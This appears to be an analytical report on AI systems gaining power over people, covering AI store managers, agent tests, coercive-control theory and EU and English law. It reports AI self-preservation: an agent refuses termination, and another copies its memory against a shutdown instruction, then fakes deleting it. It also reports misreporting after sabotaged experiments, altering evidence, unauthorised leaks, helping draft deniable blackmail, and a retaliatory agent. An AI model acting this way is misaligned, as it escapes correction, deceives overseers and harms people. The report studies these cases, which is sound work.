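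An agent may not always cooperate when somebody tries to take back control. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, a purchasing agent from the startup Andon Labs. One of them asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. Refusing may have been right, since otherwise any customer could disable the agent just by asking. The more important test would be whether it obeyed the same request from Andon Labs.

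In a simulation from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), an operator told an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to wind down its work. The agent had been instructed to comply gracefully with a shutdown, but it first copied its memory files to a public blog. When the operator told it to remove the copy, it appeared to do so but secretly made another. An agent that behaved like this could keep a copy of its user's records after she dismissed it. Keeping her money would be harder, because her bank can refuse a payment whatever the agent does.

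### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs also ran the best-documented trial of an AI with power over workers. In spring 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. The lab signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The lab told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

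News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off, most lasting 5 to 15 minutes. According to Andon's website, as quoted by Good Morning America, Luna disclosed that it was an AI "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it." When one applicant remarked that she couldn't see its face, Luna told her it was an AI and didn't have one.

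Luna said it left this out of the job advertisement because mentioning it would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones. But if a fact would put people off a job, that is a good reason to tell them. On most accounts, a human manager who hid something to avoid deterring applicants would be manipulating them. Anyone who took the job could still leave after finding out, but they might have turned down other work by then.

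Once the shop had staff, Luna gave them tasks over Slack, changed their shifts and watched the shop through security cameras. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* describes how an employee who was working alone messaged that they were heading out. Luna told them to come straight back because there were customers inside. It then checked the camera over the front door, saw an empty shop with the door open, and recorded "a significant performance issue" for the lab. Many human managers would have reacted similarly, though few check a camera within moments of receiving a message.

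The staff also depended on Luna when it wasn't there. When two doctors visited in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty couldn't accept cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised it. The doctors then spent about two weeks trying to buy two mugs by email. Luna had not refused anything, but without it the employee couldn't do an ordinary part of a shop job.

### How Luna came to recommend a dismissal

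In the summer, an employee lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, the headline in Time magazine (Perrigo, 2026), overstates how independently Claude acted.

Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, and continued lateness after a warning to fewer hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook and excused the employee's lateness, once saying that there was no problem and no need to rush. When the lab eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the rules, it found them and proposed a verbal warning, because it had no earlier warning on file.

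A message from a member of the lab's staff led Luna to change its recommendation, according to logs seen by Time and reported in The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026). The staff member told Luna that several conversations about the employee's lateness had already taken place offline, and asked it to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit." Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, admitted that this was a leading question. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

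The Next Web reports instead that Luna had spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training. Mint's version is probably more accurate because it quotes Luna's own message that no formal step was on file.

Andon Labs later replayed the decision with seven leading models and said most would have done the same. If the replays included the leading question, they mainly show that models follow strong hints from their employer. Judging by the original logs, Luna would probably have given the employee another chance. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

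### Why Luna had little power over wages

Luna's workers don't depend on Luna for their wages. Andon Labs formally employs everyone in the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. When Luna cancels a shift, people at the lab arrange the worker's pay, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report that draws on Bloomberg. Luna therefore can't punish workers financially by cancelling their shifts. In an ordinary casual job at $20 an hour, a manager who cancels an eight-hour shift costs the worker $160.

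Human review further limited Luna's power. The lab could reject a dismissal, and Petersson said the lab would step in if Luna did something illegal or unethical. A separate system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks them. The review kept Luna from firing anyone alone, but it gave the employee little protection from the lab, which had prompted the dismissal it then reviewed.

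Even with these protections, workers can feel that they have little choice. "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work," one of the remaining employees told Time, as quoted in Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. The same employee called Luna a lenient manager, so he wasn't describing a threat. He put up with an AI boss because he needed the job, as many people do with human bosses.

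The protections may not last. Andon Labs' launch post said nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone, but added "For now." Y Combinator's profile, *Andon Labs*, describes the company's aim of building organisations with no humans in the loop and calls safety from human oversight "a mirage." Luna's lenience may not last either. The shop's balance had fallen to $61,186 after five months, which Petersson blamed partly on Luna's management. He also warned that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly.

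Ordinary employers are unlikely to offer the same protection from a bad decision by an AI. *Your manager might be asking AI* (Gilman, 2025) reports that some managers were already turning to AI for major personnel decisions by mid-2025. Fortune (2026) reports that thousands of employers track workers' location, productivity or communications. In one case, managers told a pharmacist to spend less time with patients after software had counted and timed her appointments. Humans gave that order, but they based it on the software's figures, and she depended on them for her pay.

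### Secrets have no second supplier

Ruth can protect herself from a payment agent by opening another account, but switching assistants won't protect a secret she has already shared. If an assistant holds two years of her messages about an affair, she depends on whoever has those messages to keep them private, even after she stops using it.

She may not get to choose who that is. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Forty-two attorneys general then objected to a sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, Character.AI said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said the service would keep running and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

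The buyer would have little reason to threaten anyone, since one case of blackmail could destroy the business it had just bought. But it would gain power over users who never chose to confide in it. To keep their companions, they would have to accept the new owner and its prices. The buyer would also know a lot about each user's loneliness and shame, which could help it time a sales pitch.

Excluding minors deals with the most serious objection to the sale, but it doesn't protect adults, who may also have told a character things they have told nobody else. A promise from the buyer to keep their chats private would help, but Character.AI's users have already seen one company go bankrupt, and its successor could too.

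AI agents can also come across secrets that nobody meant to tell them. An agent searching someone's email for an invoice may also read a letter from their doctor or a complaint to their employer about a colleague. It may then ignore that information, reveal it or use it as leverage, depending on the model and who gives the instructions.

### What models did with private information in tests

In 2025, researchers reported that models from several developers had resorted to blackmail in simulations with invented people and companies, for example to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests, but a good score can be misleading if a model recognises the test. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of such recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The earlier 0% was therefore too reassuring, but the 7% isn't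 an estimate of how often the model would blackmail real users, since the scenario gave it unusually strong reasons to do so.

Lynch and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They searched for scenarios in which agents behaved badly, then ran the most revealing ones 20 times per model. They reported four main failures, and threats were not among them. The table covers three, in which an agent's control over work or information gave it power over the people relying on it.

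| Simulated situation | What the agent controlled | What the researchers counted | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI lab ran an experiment that the agent objected to | The code and the progress reports | Secretly changing the work | Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20, ten other models never |
| A founder hid a payment to himself from investors | Company files and email | Altering records that could be evidence against him | From 0 of 20 runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 20 of 20 (DeepSeek V4) |
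| A company published a misleading safety result | Internal messages and test results | Sending confidential information outside without permission | 9 of 260 runs across 13 models |

In one run of the lab scenario, the team overruled Gemini and restricted where it could post. Gemini then replaced part of the experiment so that nothing was tested, and reported that the run had completed without errors. The team could have cancelled Gemini's access at any time, but relied on Gemini's own reports to know whether there was a reason to do so. Gemini admitted the change only when the project lead asked specific questions about it.

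The rates are uncertain, partly because another language model scored the runs. The researchers had also adapted the scenarios to provoke particular models, so a low score for a different model may only mean that they hadn't found its weakness. Even a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs of a scenario could have a true misbehavior rate of up to about 16% in that scenario.

The clearest threat came in a separate case, in which a user seeking leverage asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to help her win a fellow board member's vote on a pay package, then asked for confidential material about him. The model found a restricted HR note about an inquiry into an undisclosed relationship. It drafted a message that he would recognise as a threat but that would look harmless to anyone else, and told her it was deniable. In another case, the same model searched an ex-wife's files for a man who wanted an advantage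 in their divorce settlement. It summarised her finances and medical debts, hid where the information came from, and deleted the evidence when he asked.

In both cases, Gemini made coercion easier for someone who might not have found the HR note or known how to word the message. It wasn't pursuing a goal of its own. An abusive partner with access to a shared computer could ask for the same kind of help, and his target would have no way to tell that an AI had helped.

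Other agents revealed secrets against their users' wishes, for better reasons. In some runs of the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models used the founder's laptop to warn people about what he was doing. In the scenario with the misleading safety result, Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't contact outsiders itself, so it gave a frightened junior employee the evidence, explained how she could get it out and helped write her post. It warned her about the risk to her career and told her several times that it wasn't asking her to act. But it also kept giving her reasons to act urgently and promised that she wouldn't be alone. This wasn't coercion, but she would have suffered almost all the harm if the agent had been mistaken.

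### Threats outside tests

Lynch and colleagues describe one real case in which an agent tried to coerce someone. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting tool, rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to make him reverse his decision.

The agent could damage his reputation without controlling his income or knowing his secrets, because it had permission to publish and readers might find the attack when they searched for his name. It also had less to lose than a human critic, since an agent has no career and can start again under another name.

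The attack fits poorly with Nozick's conditions for coercion, because the agent harmed the maintainer after he refused and apparently hadn't warned him that it would. It looks more like retaliation, but public retaliation can work as a threat to other people. The next maintainer who wants to reject an agent's code may remember this attack and decide not to argue.

Companion apps have made more direct threats. One Character.AI companion told a user it would kill itself if she left, a threat that had power over her because she cared what happened to it.

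These are very few cases given how many people use AI, and neither involved an agent that discovered a secret and threatened to reveal it. However, blackmail victims often stay silent to protect the secret, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence that such threats are rare than that published attacks are rare. Companies that keep agents' logs could search them for unreported cases, but their staff or software would then have to read more of their users' private messages.

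## When does a relationship with an AI become coercive control?

Coercive control builds up through small restrictions over months, so a single threat from a chatbot isn't enough. Researchers developed the concept by studying people with abusive partners, and few relationships with an AI seem to fit it so far. It fits best when software controls something a person can't do without, and worst when the person can delete the app and feel only briefly sad.

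### Evan Stark's theory

Evan Stark, an American sociologist who helped found an early refuge for battered women, did most to develop the idea of coercive control, especially in a 2007 book. People had previously used the term for the treatment of hostages and prisoners of war, according to *Women are safe only when they are free and equal*, an article about Stark's work.

Stark thought that police and courts misunderstood abuse because they looked for assaults and treated each one as a separate event. *Coercive Control* (Stark and Hester, 2019) reports that in Northumberland, in northern England, more than 96% of police calls about domestic abuse led to no conviction or punishment. Officers treated each complaint as new, so a man was no more likely to be punished for his fiftieth offence than for his first.

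Stark defines coercion as the use of force or threats to get a particular response, and control as getting obedience indirectly, through deprivation, exploitation and commands. Together they create a "condition of unfreedom". The main harm is the victim's loss of liberty, which continues between assaults and can occur without any.

Isolation removes people who might notice the abuse or offer a place to stay. Men in *Experiences and Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Northern Ireland* described partners who drove away their friends and relatives, which reinforced the idea that they could rely only on the partner. Monitoring makes it risky to disobey, and some of these men had to account for their whereabouts even during the working day. Rules about dress, cooking or cleaning let the abuser control the victim even when they are apart.

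Intimidation makes victims follow the rules. *How Does Barbe-Bleue Subjugate His Wives?*, a review of research on psychological coercion, describes victims who constantly watch their own behaviour for fear of upsetting the abuser. The abuser may then rarely need to threaten them. Deprivation takes away the means to resist or leave. In an example from *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself*, someone regularly takes a partner's car just before work. If this happened once, it would be annoying, but if it happened every week, the partner could lose their job.

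Control can be dangerous even without much violence. Stark and Hester describe a study of 965 separated couples whom an Arizona court had ordered into mediation. Of the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after separating, 80% had experienced moderate or high control during the marriage but little or no physical violence. An officer who asked only about past assaults would probably have thought most of these women were safe. The women were recalling marriages that had ended, which may have affected their answers.

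### Criticisms of the concept

Coercive control is hard to measure. *The Criminalisation of Coercive Control* (Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon, 2019) reports that a 2017 review found 22 ways of defining and measuring it.

Walby and Towers (2018), in *Untangling the concept of coercive control*, would rather count violent crimes, since they regard all violence as coercive. They object that Stark excludes what he calls "fights" from abuse and relies too much on the abuser's motives. They also point out that, under British crime-recording rules introduced in 2016, police record a whole course of controlling behaviour as one assault without injury, even if it included an attack that caused grievous bodily harm. In their view, violence tends to escalate when the victim lacks the money and other resources to resist or get away.

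Donovan and Barnes (2019) reply in *Re-tangling the concept of coercive control* that counting violent acts can identify the wrong person as the abuser. If a woman picks up a weapon after years of rules and insults, the count may make her look like the more dangerous partner. Counting also misses a man who controls his boyfriend by threatening to out him. And a victim may lack money because her partner took it, so her poverty and his motives aren't competing explanations. These are good replies, but they don't make control easier to measure.

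The role of gender is also disputed. Stark considers the coercive control of women inseparable from sexual inequality, which gives a man's rules about housework or dress much of their force. But a British survey of 746 lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people, which Stark and Hester cite, found coercive control in same-sex relationships too. Inequality between men and women may make control easier and more common, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

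*Understanding Intimate Partner Violence* (Tolmie, Smith and Wilson, 2023) argues that the concept of coercive control takes too little account of people other than the abuser. It describes Terri Friesen, a Māori woman in New Zealand whose violent partner wouldn't let her go shopping or look at other people. After their baby died in 1989, police threatened to put her two-year-old daughter into care, or send the girl home alone with him, unless Friesen confessed. She confessed to killing the baby, although he had done it, and a court didn't quash her conviction until 2018. He had power over her partly because she couldn't trust the police to help.

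### What carries over to an AI

The focus on patterns also suits relationships with AI. One sympathetic reply is harmless, but hundreds of replies that encourage someone to stay at home might not be. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patterns in 114 conversations between 110 adults and their Character.AI or Replika companions, excluding conversations that were only role-play.

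The study distinguishes emotional overreliance, such as relying on the AI compulsively or to the exclusion of other people, from harm that results from the relationship. Signs of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations (about 72) and visible harm in 10.5% (about 12). Only 9.8% of users' messages showed any sign of overreliance, so checking a single message would usually have revealed none.

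The users had volunteered their chats, so these aren't estimates for users in general. Half the chat histories with usable dates covered about two and a half hours or less, which is too little time to see control develop.

Some of the tactics human abusers use are also possible with AI. Tolmie and colleagues note that abusers learn by trial and error what works on a particular person. A company that keeps whichever messages bring users back could similarly learn what works on its customers without understanding why. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that a companion that is always available could monitor someone more closely than a human partner can.

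Physical violence is mostly absent from relationships with an AI. In one study that Stark and Hester cite, more than 90% of women experienced further abuse after leaving a controlling man. Friesen ran away ten times, and her partner came after her with armed associates. An AI companion can send unwanted notifications, but it can't physically follow a user who leaves.

An AI is also harder to influence in return. Shame or the fear of losing someone's respect may restrain a human partner, but these pressures don't work on software.

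### Appropriate relationships with AI assistants

A relationship can be bad for someone without being controlling. In a paper for the 2024 AIES conference on AI and ethics, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us*, set out minimum standards for relationships with AI assistants. They draw four values from ethical theories about human relationships:

- Benefit means that the burdens of a relationship shouldn't consistently outweigh what the person gets from it.
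- Flourishing means that she should have room to develop. An assistant that always agrees with her may fail this standard even if she enjoys it.
- Autonomy means that she acts on motives of her own. Her consent counts only if she is capable of giving it, gives it voluntarily and knows the relevant facts.
- Care means that whoever meets someone's needs should pay attention to them and take responsibility. Because software may only simulate care, this duty falls on the developer.

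The last value covers cases that a test of consent can miss. In one example from Manzini and colleagues, a visually impaired man doesn't register for a public assistance programme because his AI already helps him get around the city. If the company withdraws the service, he may be stranded even though nobody deceived him. Manzini and colleagues call this material dependence, and distinguish it from emotional dependence, in which attachment makes it hard to leave. They think developers should plan to limit the harm to users who depend on a service if it has to close.

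The paper acknowledges that its values come from Western philosophy, and that people may want something from an AI that they wouldn't want from another person. Its framework is useful for judging a product's design, but it is too broad to identify coercive control, because a flattering assistant might stunt someone's development and still leave her free to do as she likes.

### A test with five questions

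The following questions come from several fields. The combined test is this report's own, and nobody has validated it.

| Question | Where it comes from | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the influence open? | Philosophy of manipulation, and the rule that consent must be informed | She doesn't know why the AI gives this advice |
| Whose interests does it serve? | Work on conflicts of interest, and the values of benefit and care | The company gains when she does worse |
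| Can she leave at a bearable cost? | Emerson's theory of power, and Manzini and colleagues' work on dependence | She would lose her home, or can't face the loss |
| Does she keep outside relationships? | Stark's work on isolation | She has stopped seeing people who might disagree with the AI |
| Who controls the resources? | Research on economic abuse, and Stark's work on deprivation | She needs the AI's approval to spend her wages |

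The test applies only to a lasting pattern of pressure, rules or conditions. Without one, bad answers show only that a person is vulnerable to control. For example, a mortgage lender has a great deal of power over a borrower but doesn't tell her which friends to see.

Adding up the bad answers wouldn't work either. An abusive husband may be quite open about his rules, and a bank's hidden commission isn't coercive control if the customer can leave tomorrow. It is more sensible to call a relationship coercive control only if three things are true:

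1. The person can't leave at a bearable cost.
2. She has lost outside relationships or control of resources.
3. The AI, or someone using it, repeatedly takes advantage of this to restrict how she lives.

Asking how open the AI is and whose interests it serves helps show whether the relationship is also manipulative or exploitative. The banking assistant would meet all three conditions if the customer had no other way to get her money, because it discouraged her from talking to her sister, made her explain withdrawals and released money only when she obeyed.

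### Applying it to four cases

The table gives the most likely answers, which could change with the details.

| | Companion that pleads | Agent with sole access to money | AI manager | AI that a user asks to command her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open? | The plea is, but the business reason may not be | Possibly | Orders usually are | Yes, at first |
| Whose interests? | Mostly the company's | Depends who sets the rules | The employer's | The user's, and perhaps the company's |
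| Can she leave? | Usually | Not quickly | Depends on other jobs | Usually |
| Outside relationships? | Usually | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Who controls resources? | The user, except for the companion itself | The agent or its operator | The employer controls wages | The user |
| Coercive control? | Rarely | Yes, if it restricts her life | Not usually | Not while she can stop it |

A companion that begs a user to stay pressures her, but she can usually close the app and keep her friends and money. The pressure is more serious if the companion also comes between her and other people. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had parents who didn't want her to go to a concert, and her companion promised to stay by her side even if others didn't understand her. When another participant said she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that this might be good for her but reminded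 her that she always had her companion. A kind friend could give either reply, so a researcher would need to check whether the companion kept discouraging or replacing other relationships.

A needy companion can still be controlling. Donovan and Barnes note that abusive partners are often the needier ones, and that victims can feel like the stronger person who has to look after their partner. Users who spend their mornings reassuring an insecure companion are in a similar position. The Character.AI companion that objected to a user's dress and threatened suicide used both rules and intimidation. But the user left, so this looks more like an attempt at control than a lasting loss of freedom.

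The answer might be different for Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide. According to Nguyen and colleagues, his mother alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes the chatbot as repeatedly possessive. If these accounts are right, he had lost much of his outside life and may have found leaving the chatbot unbearable. It would still be hard to establish how much of his withdrawal the chatbot caused.

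The clearest case is an agent with sole access to someone's money. Suppose Daniel's agent pays his bills and lets him spend the rest of his wages as he likes. He depends on it, but it isn't controlling him. Now suppose it gives him £60 a week for food, demands a reason for every other purchase and won't pay the train fare to visit his brother. If this continues, it is coercive control, even if the budget is sensible. If his girlfriend wrote the rules, she is controlling him through the agent.

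An AI manager is different because people expect orders at work. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp et al., 2025) argues that appropriate behaviour for an AI depends on its role. A boss may give orders that would generally be inappropriate from a friend. Luna's staff at Andon Market took its orders, but this was supervision rather than coercive control because they had guaranteed pay and could go home. It would be closer to coercive control if Luna also ran the workers' housing and threatened to evict them for spending their evenings with people it disapproved of.

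Someone who asks an AI to command her, as a few Claude users did, may be making an unwise choice, but she wrote the rules and can usually stop by closing the chat. If the AI drops the role as soon as she tries to stop, she is still in charge. But if it insists that she has no right to leave, and she has come to believe it, her original request is no longer good evidence that she is in charge.

### Where the test gives no clear answer

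When the companion app Soulmate was about to close, some users reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Such distress doesn't by itself show that a relationship is controlling, since losing a good friend also hurts. It matters more whether the AI exploits the distress, for example by saying it will die if the user leaves.

The question about outside relationships works badly for someone who was already lonely, because she may have no friends for the AI to drive away. It would be more useful to know whether she has given up trying to make any, but chat logs may not show that, and she might have given up even without the AI.

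The test also can't easily distinguish control from poverty. If one of Luna's workers can't afford to leave, the employer has more power over him, but perhaps nobody deliberately limited his alternatives.

Finally, a person who would lose almost nothing by leaving may still feel unable to leave. Nguyen and colleagues found that reduced confidence in personal judgement was one of the patterns in the conversations they studied. Someone who asks an AI about every decision might feel she needs its approval to stop asking, and her friends would probably notice this before she did.

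### Does coercive control require intent?

The British guidance describes an abuser who acts purposefully. Stark's definition, as reported in the article about him, goes further and describes "malevolent conduct" that secures family resources for personal gain. If malice is essential, software without intentions can't coercively control anyone, and a company that only wanted more subscribers might not meet the definition either.

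Donovan and Barnes reasonably care about motives because they help distinguish an abuser from a victim who hits back. That reason hardly applies to a companion app, since nobody needs to ask whether the app was defending itself against the user. Manzini and colleagues also note that people can become dependent on an assistant, and open to manipulation, without the assistant or its developer intending it.

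As with manipulation, whether a relationship is coercive control is a separate question from who is to blame. A product's design alone can take away someone's freedom, and the company can be responsible even if it didn't want to dominate anyone. Similarly, a landlord who locks a fire exit to stop burglars also traps his tenants, and he is responsible if he knew they had no other way out.

The term "coercive control" could be stretched too far, to cover every product that people find hard to give up. A supermarket loyalty scheme, for example, makes shopping elsewhere slightly more expensive, but it doesn't restrict how anyone lives.

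### Can someone consent to being controlled?

Suppose a gambler asks an AI agent to hold his wages and block all payments to betting sites, however much he later pleads. He can cancel the arrangement with a week's notice. This looks more like self-control than coercive control, because he chose the purpose of the restrictions and can always end them.

His consent wouldn't cover everything the agent might do later. If the company changed the notice period to a year, or the agent began blocking payments for evenings with friends it classed as a bad influence, he would have to agree again. Manzini and colleagues doubt that accepting terms and conditions at the start is enough, because people can't foresee how a general assistant will affect their lives. They call for research into ways to respect users' autonomy over time without constantly interrupting them for permission.

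People also limit themselves for relationships they value. Stark and Hester describe interviews with divorcing mothers in which the most common pattern of control, ahead of force, was "constraint through commitment", where one or both partners restricted themselves or each other to keep the marriage going. A user who stays in one evening to talk to a companion may be making a similar choice, and it would be insulting to assume that she is irrational.

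Consent rules out coercive control only while the person can withdraw it. Even then, she needs advice from a source other than the AI about whether to withdraw it, because an AI that shapes what she wants can also shape her willingness to continue.

### Is unchecked power wrong if its holder is kind?

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that Daniel is not free, even though his agent pays all his bills and never refuses a purchase. In Pettit's view, one party dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices without being subject to proper control. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because the master could start giving orders at any time.

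Pettit thinks only agents can dominate, but he counts organisations as agents. So the company behind Daniel's software could dominate him whether or not the software can. Manzini and colleagues describe a similar imbalance, in which developers can make decisions that greatly affect users while facing little risk themselves.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is. They think a slave whose kind master will almost certainly never interfere loses much less freedom than Pettit suggests. They have a point, since almost everyone is at the mercy of somebody who could harm them. But Daniel can't easily estimate that likelihood when a new owner or a software update could change the agent overnight. People who live at someone else's mercy also tend to watch what they say, even when nobody has threatened them.

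Domination in Pettit's sense is different from coercive control, which requires someone or something to restrict the person's life. The idea of domination is more useful as a reason to give Daniel protection, such as a second account or a right of appeal, before the agent refuses to pay his train fare.

### Does protection become paternalism?

An attempt to protect someone from control can be controlling too. An assistant that locked a woman out every evening so that she would see more of her friends would be making rules about her social life. Manzini and colleagues suggest milder measures for adults, such as a notice after prolonged use, and firmer time limits that parents can set. They leave open whether an assistant should do what users want now or what is good for them in the long run.

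Removing a companion can also do harm. Replika's users grieved when the company removed the chatbot's romantic features, and *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites reports of serious mental health crises after such sudden changes. A regulator that ordered one might hurt some of the people it meant to protect.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend graduated responses to recurring patterns of overreliance. This should interfere less with people who have had one bad evening. But a company could find those patterns only by analysing months of intimate conversations, and users might reasonably object, since close monitoring is part of what makes a relationship controlling.

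Stark wanted police and social services to put less effort into encouraging victims to leave and more into denying abusers access to them, according to The Advocates for Human Rights' *Coercive Control* (2012). His approach suggests restricting what AI companies do before restricting their customers. Limiting adults to an hour a day with AI companions would need much better evidence than banning the companions from threatening suicide when someone leaves, because people who enjoy the companions would lose very little from the ban and much more from the limit.

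## What does the law forbid, and who is held responsible?

Legislators and judges made most of the relevant law to deal with other problems, before chatbots existed. We can use one example to test how well that law applies to chatbots. Margaret is a widow of 79 with £50,000 in savings. For two years she has talked every evening to an AI companion, which also helps her with her bills, and she trusts it more than she trusts her son. One evening it writes that the company will have to shut it down unless its friends help. She sends the company £40,000. The company is in no danger of closing, but nobody there wrote the message. The software has learned that pleas like this bring in money.

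### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

If Margaret lives in the EU, the first law to check is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. It applies only if four conditions are all met:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
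4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Margaret's gift probably meets all four. The plea was false, so it was deceptive. Under the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the word "purposefully" does not require that anyone planned the manipulation. It also covers a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or by gaming the human feedback used to train it. The company's best defence would be that the plea was incidental and that it had taken suitable precautions. That would be hard to maintain if its own figures showed the pleas raising money month after month.

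Those figures would also help show whether the third condition is met. If honest requests for support raised far less, many donors presumably gave because of the lie. Under the guidelines, the assessment of harm depends on how severe it is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing 80% of her savings at 79 should be enough to count.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like (a), it requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The guidelines give the example of a system that targets older people with deceptive investment schemes. For (b) to apply on the basis of age, the companion must have exploited something that comes with age, such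 as difficulty following figures. If it exploited only her loneliness, the guidelines say that (b) doesn't apply, because anyone can be lonely, though (a) still might.

The guidelines don't treat most companion apps as prohibited. A companion can be human-like and engaging as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide, notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

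More than one company may be responsible. If the maker of Margaret's companion rents its language model from a larger developer, then under the guidelines the developer should take feasible precautions against manipulation, and the maker should not bypass them. Article 5 also applies to systems released as free, open-source software.

### Who enforces the ban?

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but enforcement has barely begun. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the start of enforcement by national authorities in August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) puts it on 2 August 2026 and adds that countries were still designating their authorities in May. Either way, few authorities could have done much before this summer. The Commission's own powers to investigate began in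 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). No authority seems to have published a decision under (a) or (b) by early December.

The EU has since amended Article 5, but the changes would not help Margaret. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes two bans, in force since 2 December, on AI-generated sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The same amendments give the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. National authorities would usually remain responsible for a companion that runs on someone else's model.

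When the Commission asked member states whether Article 5 needed other changes, most said no, largely because nobody had enough experience with it yet. The Commission thinks the most harmful AI companions may already be illegal and plans to monitor the rest.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A small developer with a turnover of €100,000 could be fined at most €7,000, much less than Margaret gave. She can complain to an authority, but the fine wouldn't go to her.

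### Undue influence in English law

Margaret might have a stronger case in England, where a court can set aside a gift if the recipient obtained it through undue influence. She could prove that the company actually pressured her or, more usefully, prove two facts that together shift the burden of proof to the company.

The idea is old. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined an Anglican sisterhood, promised poverty and obedience, and given it about £7,000. Its rules forbade her to ask outsiders for advice without permission from the superior, Miss Skinner. Nobody showed that Miss Skinner had bullied her or kept the money for herself. The Court of Appeal still thought the woman could have recovered whatever was left if she had acted promptly, but she lost because she had waited about six years after leaving.

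The House of Lords restated the test for undue influence in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), which concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. The claimant must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction calls for explanation. If she shows both, the court will normally infer undue influence unless the other side produces evidence against it. The law presumes the influence in some relationships, such as solicitor and client, but not between a chatbot company and its users. Where the law presumes it, the claimant only needs to show that the transaction calls for explanation.

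Margaret's chat history should establish the trust, since the companion helped with her bills. Her payment also needs explaining, unlike a £10 monthly subscription, because people don't ordinarily give a software company four-fifths of their savings. The company would then have to show that she gave the money freely and with full understanding, usually by proving that she had independent advice. Advice from the companion wouldn't count.

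It is harder to say whether the doctrine applies to a machine at all. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, note that courts have generally applied it to influence between humans. The company could argue that Margaret trusted a character and hardly thought about the business behind it. No English court seems to have ruled on this.

A judge could reasonably treat the companion's messages to Margaret as the company's own. It shouldn't matter that nobody at the company meant to exploit her. In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), a retired teacher gave nearly £300,000 to a neighbour who had been looking after him, and the Court of Appeal set the gifts aside even assuming the neighbour had behaved impeccably. Under an old rule, an innocent person also can't keep a gift that someone else obtained for him by undue influence. But that rule wouldn't help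 Margaret unless the court first accepted that software can exert such influence.

### Coercive control needs a personal connection

Controlling or coercive behaviour is a crime in England and Wales under section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, with a maximum sentence of five years. The prosecution must prove that:

- the defendant repeatedly or continuously behaved in a controlling or coercive way towards the victim;
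- the two were personally connected at the time;
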